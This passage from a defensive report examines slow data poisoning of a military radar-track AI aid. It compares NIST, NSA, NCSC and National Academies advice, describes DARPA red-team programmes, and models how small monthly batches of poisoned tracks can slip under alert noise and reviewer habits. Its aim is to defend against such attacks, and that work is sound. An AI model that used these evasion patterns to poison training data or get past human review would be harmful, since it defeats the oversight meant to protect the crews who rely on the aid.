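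Elsewhere the committee puts great trust in network security, arguing that a "zero trust" approach, which authenticates every user, device and sensor, would protect against many or all of the ways to attack an AI system. The neighbour's flights would pass every check. The committee also finds that most published attacks need unrestricted access to the model and are unlikely to be practical against well-protected Air Force systems. That finding is reasonable for many laboratory attacks but doesn't apply to an adversary that acts only through its own behaviour.

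Separate departments can also all miss a problem that involves no break-in and no broken part. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by staff of the Pentagon's AI office and two research organisations, describes penetration testers who check only familiar software weaknesses and a safety board that checks only mechanical reliability. Both approve the system, and nobody examines what hostile inputs could do to the AI. Kapusta and colleagues propose a single file of evidence for each system, with approval stages and repeated testing after the system enters service.

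The table compares how far each body's advice addresses slow manipulation.

| Source | Most relevant advice | Slow manipulation during use |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Clean the training data, train robustly and trace poison to its source | Notes that real attackers counted on models being continuously updated |
| NSA and partners | Sign every data revision and check the model whenever new data enter | Treats slow change as probable drift |
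| NCSC | Compare updates with the original or previous version, and keep a way back | Covered if owners compare with the original |
| National Academies | Test on data kept out of training, monitor in use and attack your own systems | Named as a risk of retraining on operational data |
| Kapusta and colleagues | Control versions and retest at intervals | Covered as part of drift in general |

A separate NCSC paper sorts attacks on machine learning into seven classes, including training data poisoning, according to Digital Watch's *UK NCSC publishes framework on adversarial attacks against AI systems*. None of the seven is specific to slow attacks. The centre concedes that many machine learning defences are not yet mature or widely used. Europe's telecoms standards body has also issued baseline security requirements for AI that address data poisoning, but in early 2026 it was still developing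 a way to check whether products comply, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

### Red teams

DARPA has funded two programmes in this area. One of them, GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), announced in 2019, supported research on defences and produced free software for testing them. The software includes poisoning attacks, but a typical test trains a model once on a poisoned dataset and measures the damage, without simulating an enemy who watches the system for months and adjusts the attack.

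SABER, a newer programme, aims to build a red team (a group that plays the enemy) to attack military AI under realistic conditions. According to a programme description on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, researchers have typically tested attacks with much more control than they could expect on a battlefield. Field exercises are better suited to testing camouflage or decoys than gradual poisoning, because few exercises last the two years that such poisoning might take.

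The defenders could test gradual poisoning on a computer instead. They would give the red team a copy of the radar log and let it add eight tracks to the first month, 16 to the second and so on, retraining the aid after each month. The test might take a few days, and the defenders would see which update, if any, their checks caught. The National Academies committee recommends a similar test for hidden triggers, in which testers deliberately make a model fail and check that the monitoring software detects the failure.

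Red-team testing would show only how well the defences work against attacks the red team thought of. The committee found that defences built against known attacks are not effective against new ones, and that making a model more robust often seems to lower its performance.

### What a reviewer can see

A human reviewer can notice things that no test covers, such as a sudden interest in one stretch of border. But at a minute per track, one analyst would need 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, to check 10,000 tracks. So the analyst would probably look only at the tracks that caused alerts.

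In the first month of the campaign, eight of about 108 such tracks are part of the neighbour's plan. Each shows a drone that really did turn back, so "harmless" looks like the right label. The monthly number of alerts normally varies by about ten, so the extra eight don't stand out. A reviewer who added up nine months would have a better chance of noticing them, because the total would be about 972 alerts instead of 900, and chance alone would change it by only about 30.

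A slow campaign also gives reviewers more opportunities to catch the problem. If each review had an independent 20 per cent chance of catching it, nine reviews would have an 87 per cent chance of catching it at least once. In practice the reviews are not independent. The same officer may look at the same kind of summary every month, and an officer who approved a rise of 0.011 in March has little reason to refuse another in April.

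The officer also has a reason to approve the update. Refusing it leaves crews with an older model, and if that model misses a new missile, everyone will know who refused. The damage from a poisoned update may not show for years. A deadline makes approval still more likely, because investigating an update takes longer than signing it.

There is little direct evidence on how well such reviews work. NSA and its partners warn that subtle changes to data can look valid to human reviewers and still affect a model, and the National Academies committee found that the effects of attacks on people and AI working together are poorly understood. The most promising improvement is probably to give reviewers information the model never had, such as wreckage or intelligence about the neighbour's plans. They should also see every change since the original version, so they judge the whole rise in θ rather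 than one month of it.

### A faster route for confirmed attacks

Suppose the defenders hold every track for three months and then spend a month on training, testing and approval. If the neighbour introduced a missile that the aid scored at 0.50, crews would wait at least four months for a model that recognised it.

The defenders could wait less time before using evidence that is hard to fake. The neighbour can easily send a drone and turn it back, so that flight proves little. A missile that hits a building is stronger evidence, because it leaves wreckage that the neighbour can't stage without attacking. The defenders could include confirmed attacks in the next update within days and keep the long wait for everything else. Until the update was ready, they could add a rule by hand, such as an alert for anything that flies below 100 metres at more than 200 metres a second. The rule wouldn't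 change the rest of the model, and the crew could delete it later.

They could also let an update go through quickly if it made the aid more likely to alert, but require the full review if it made the aid less likely to alert. That would block the neighbour's easiest way to hide a missile, though they would have to put up with false alarms for longer.

During a war, the neighbour could try to exploit the faster route by sending a few cheap armed drones that imitate airliners. Each would count as a confirmed attack, so even an urgent update needs a test on recorded airliner flights. The defenders already have thousands of these recordings, and the test could take hours instead of months.
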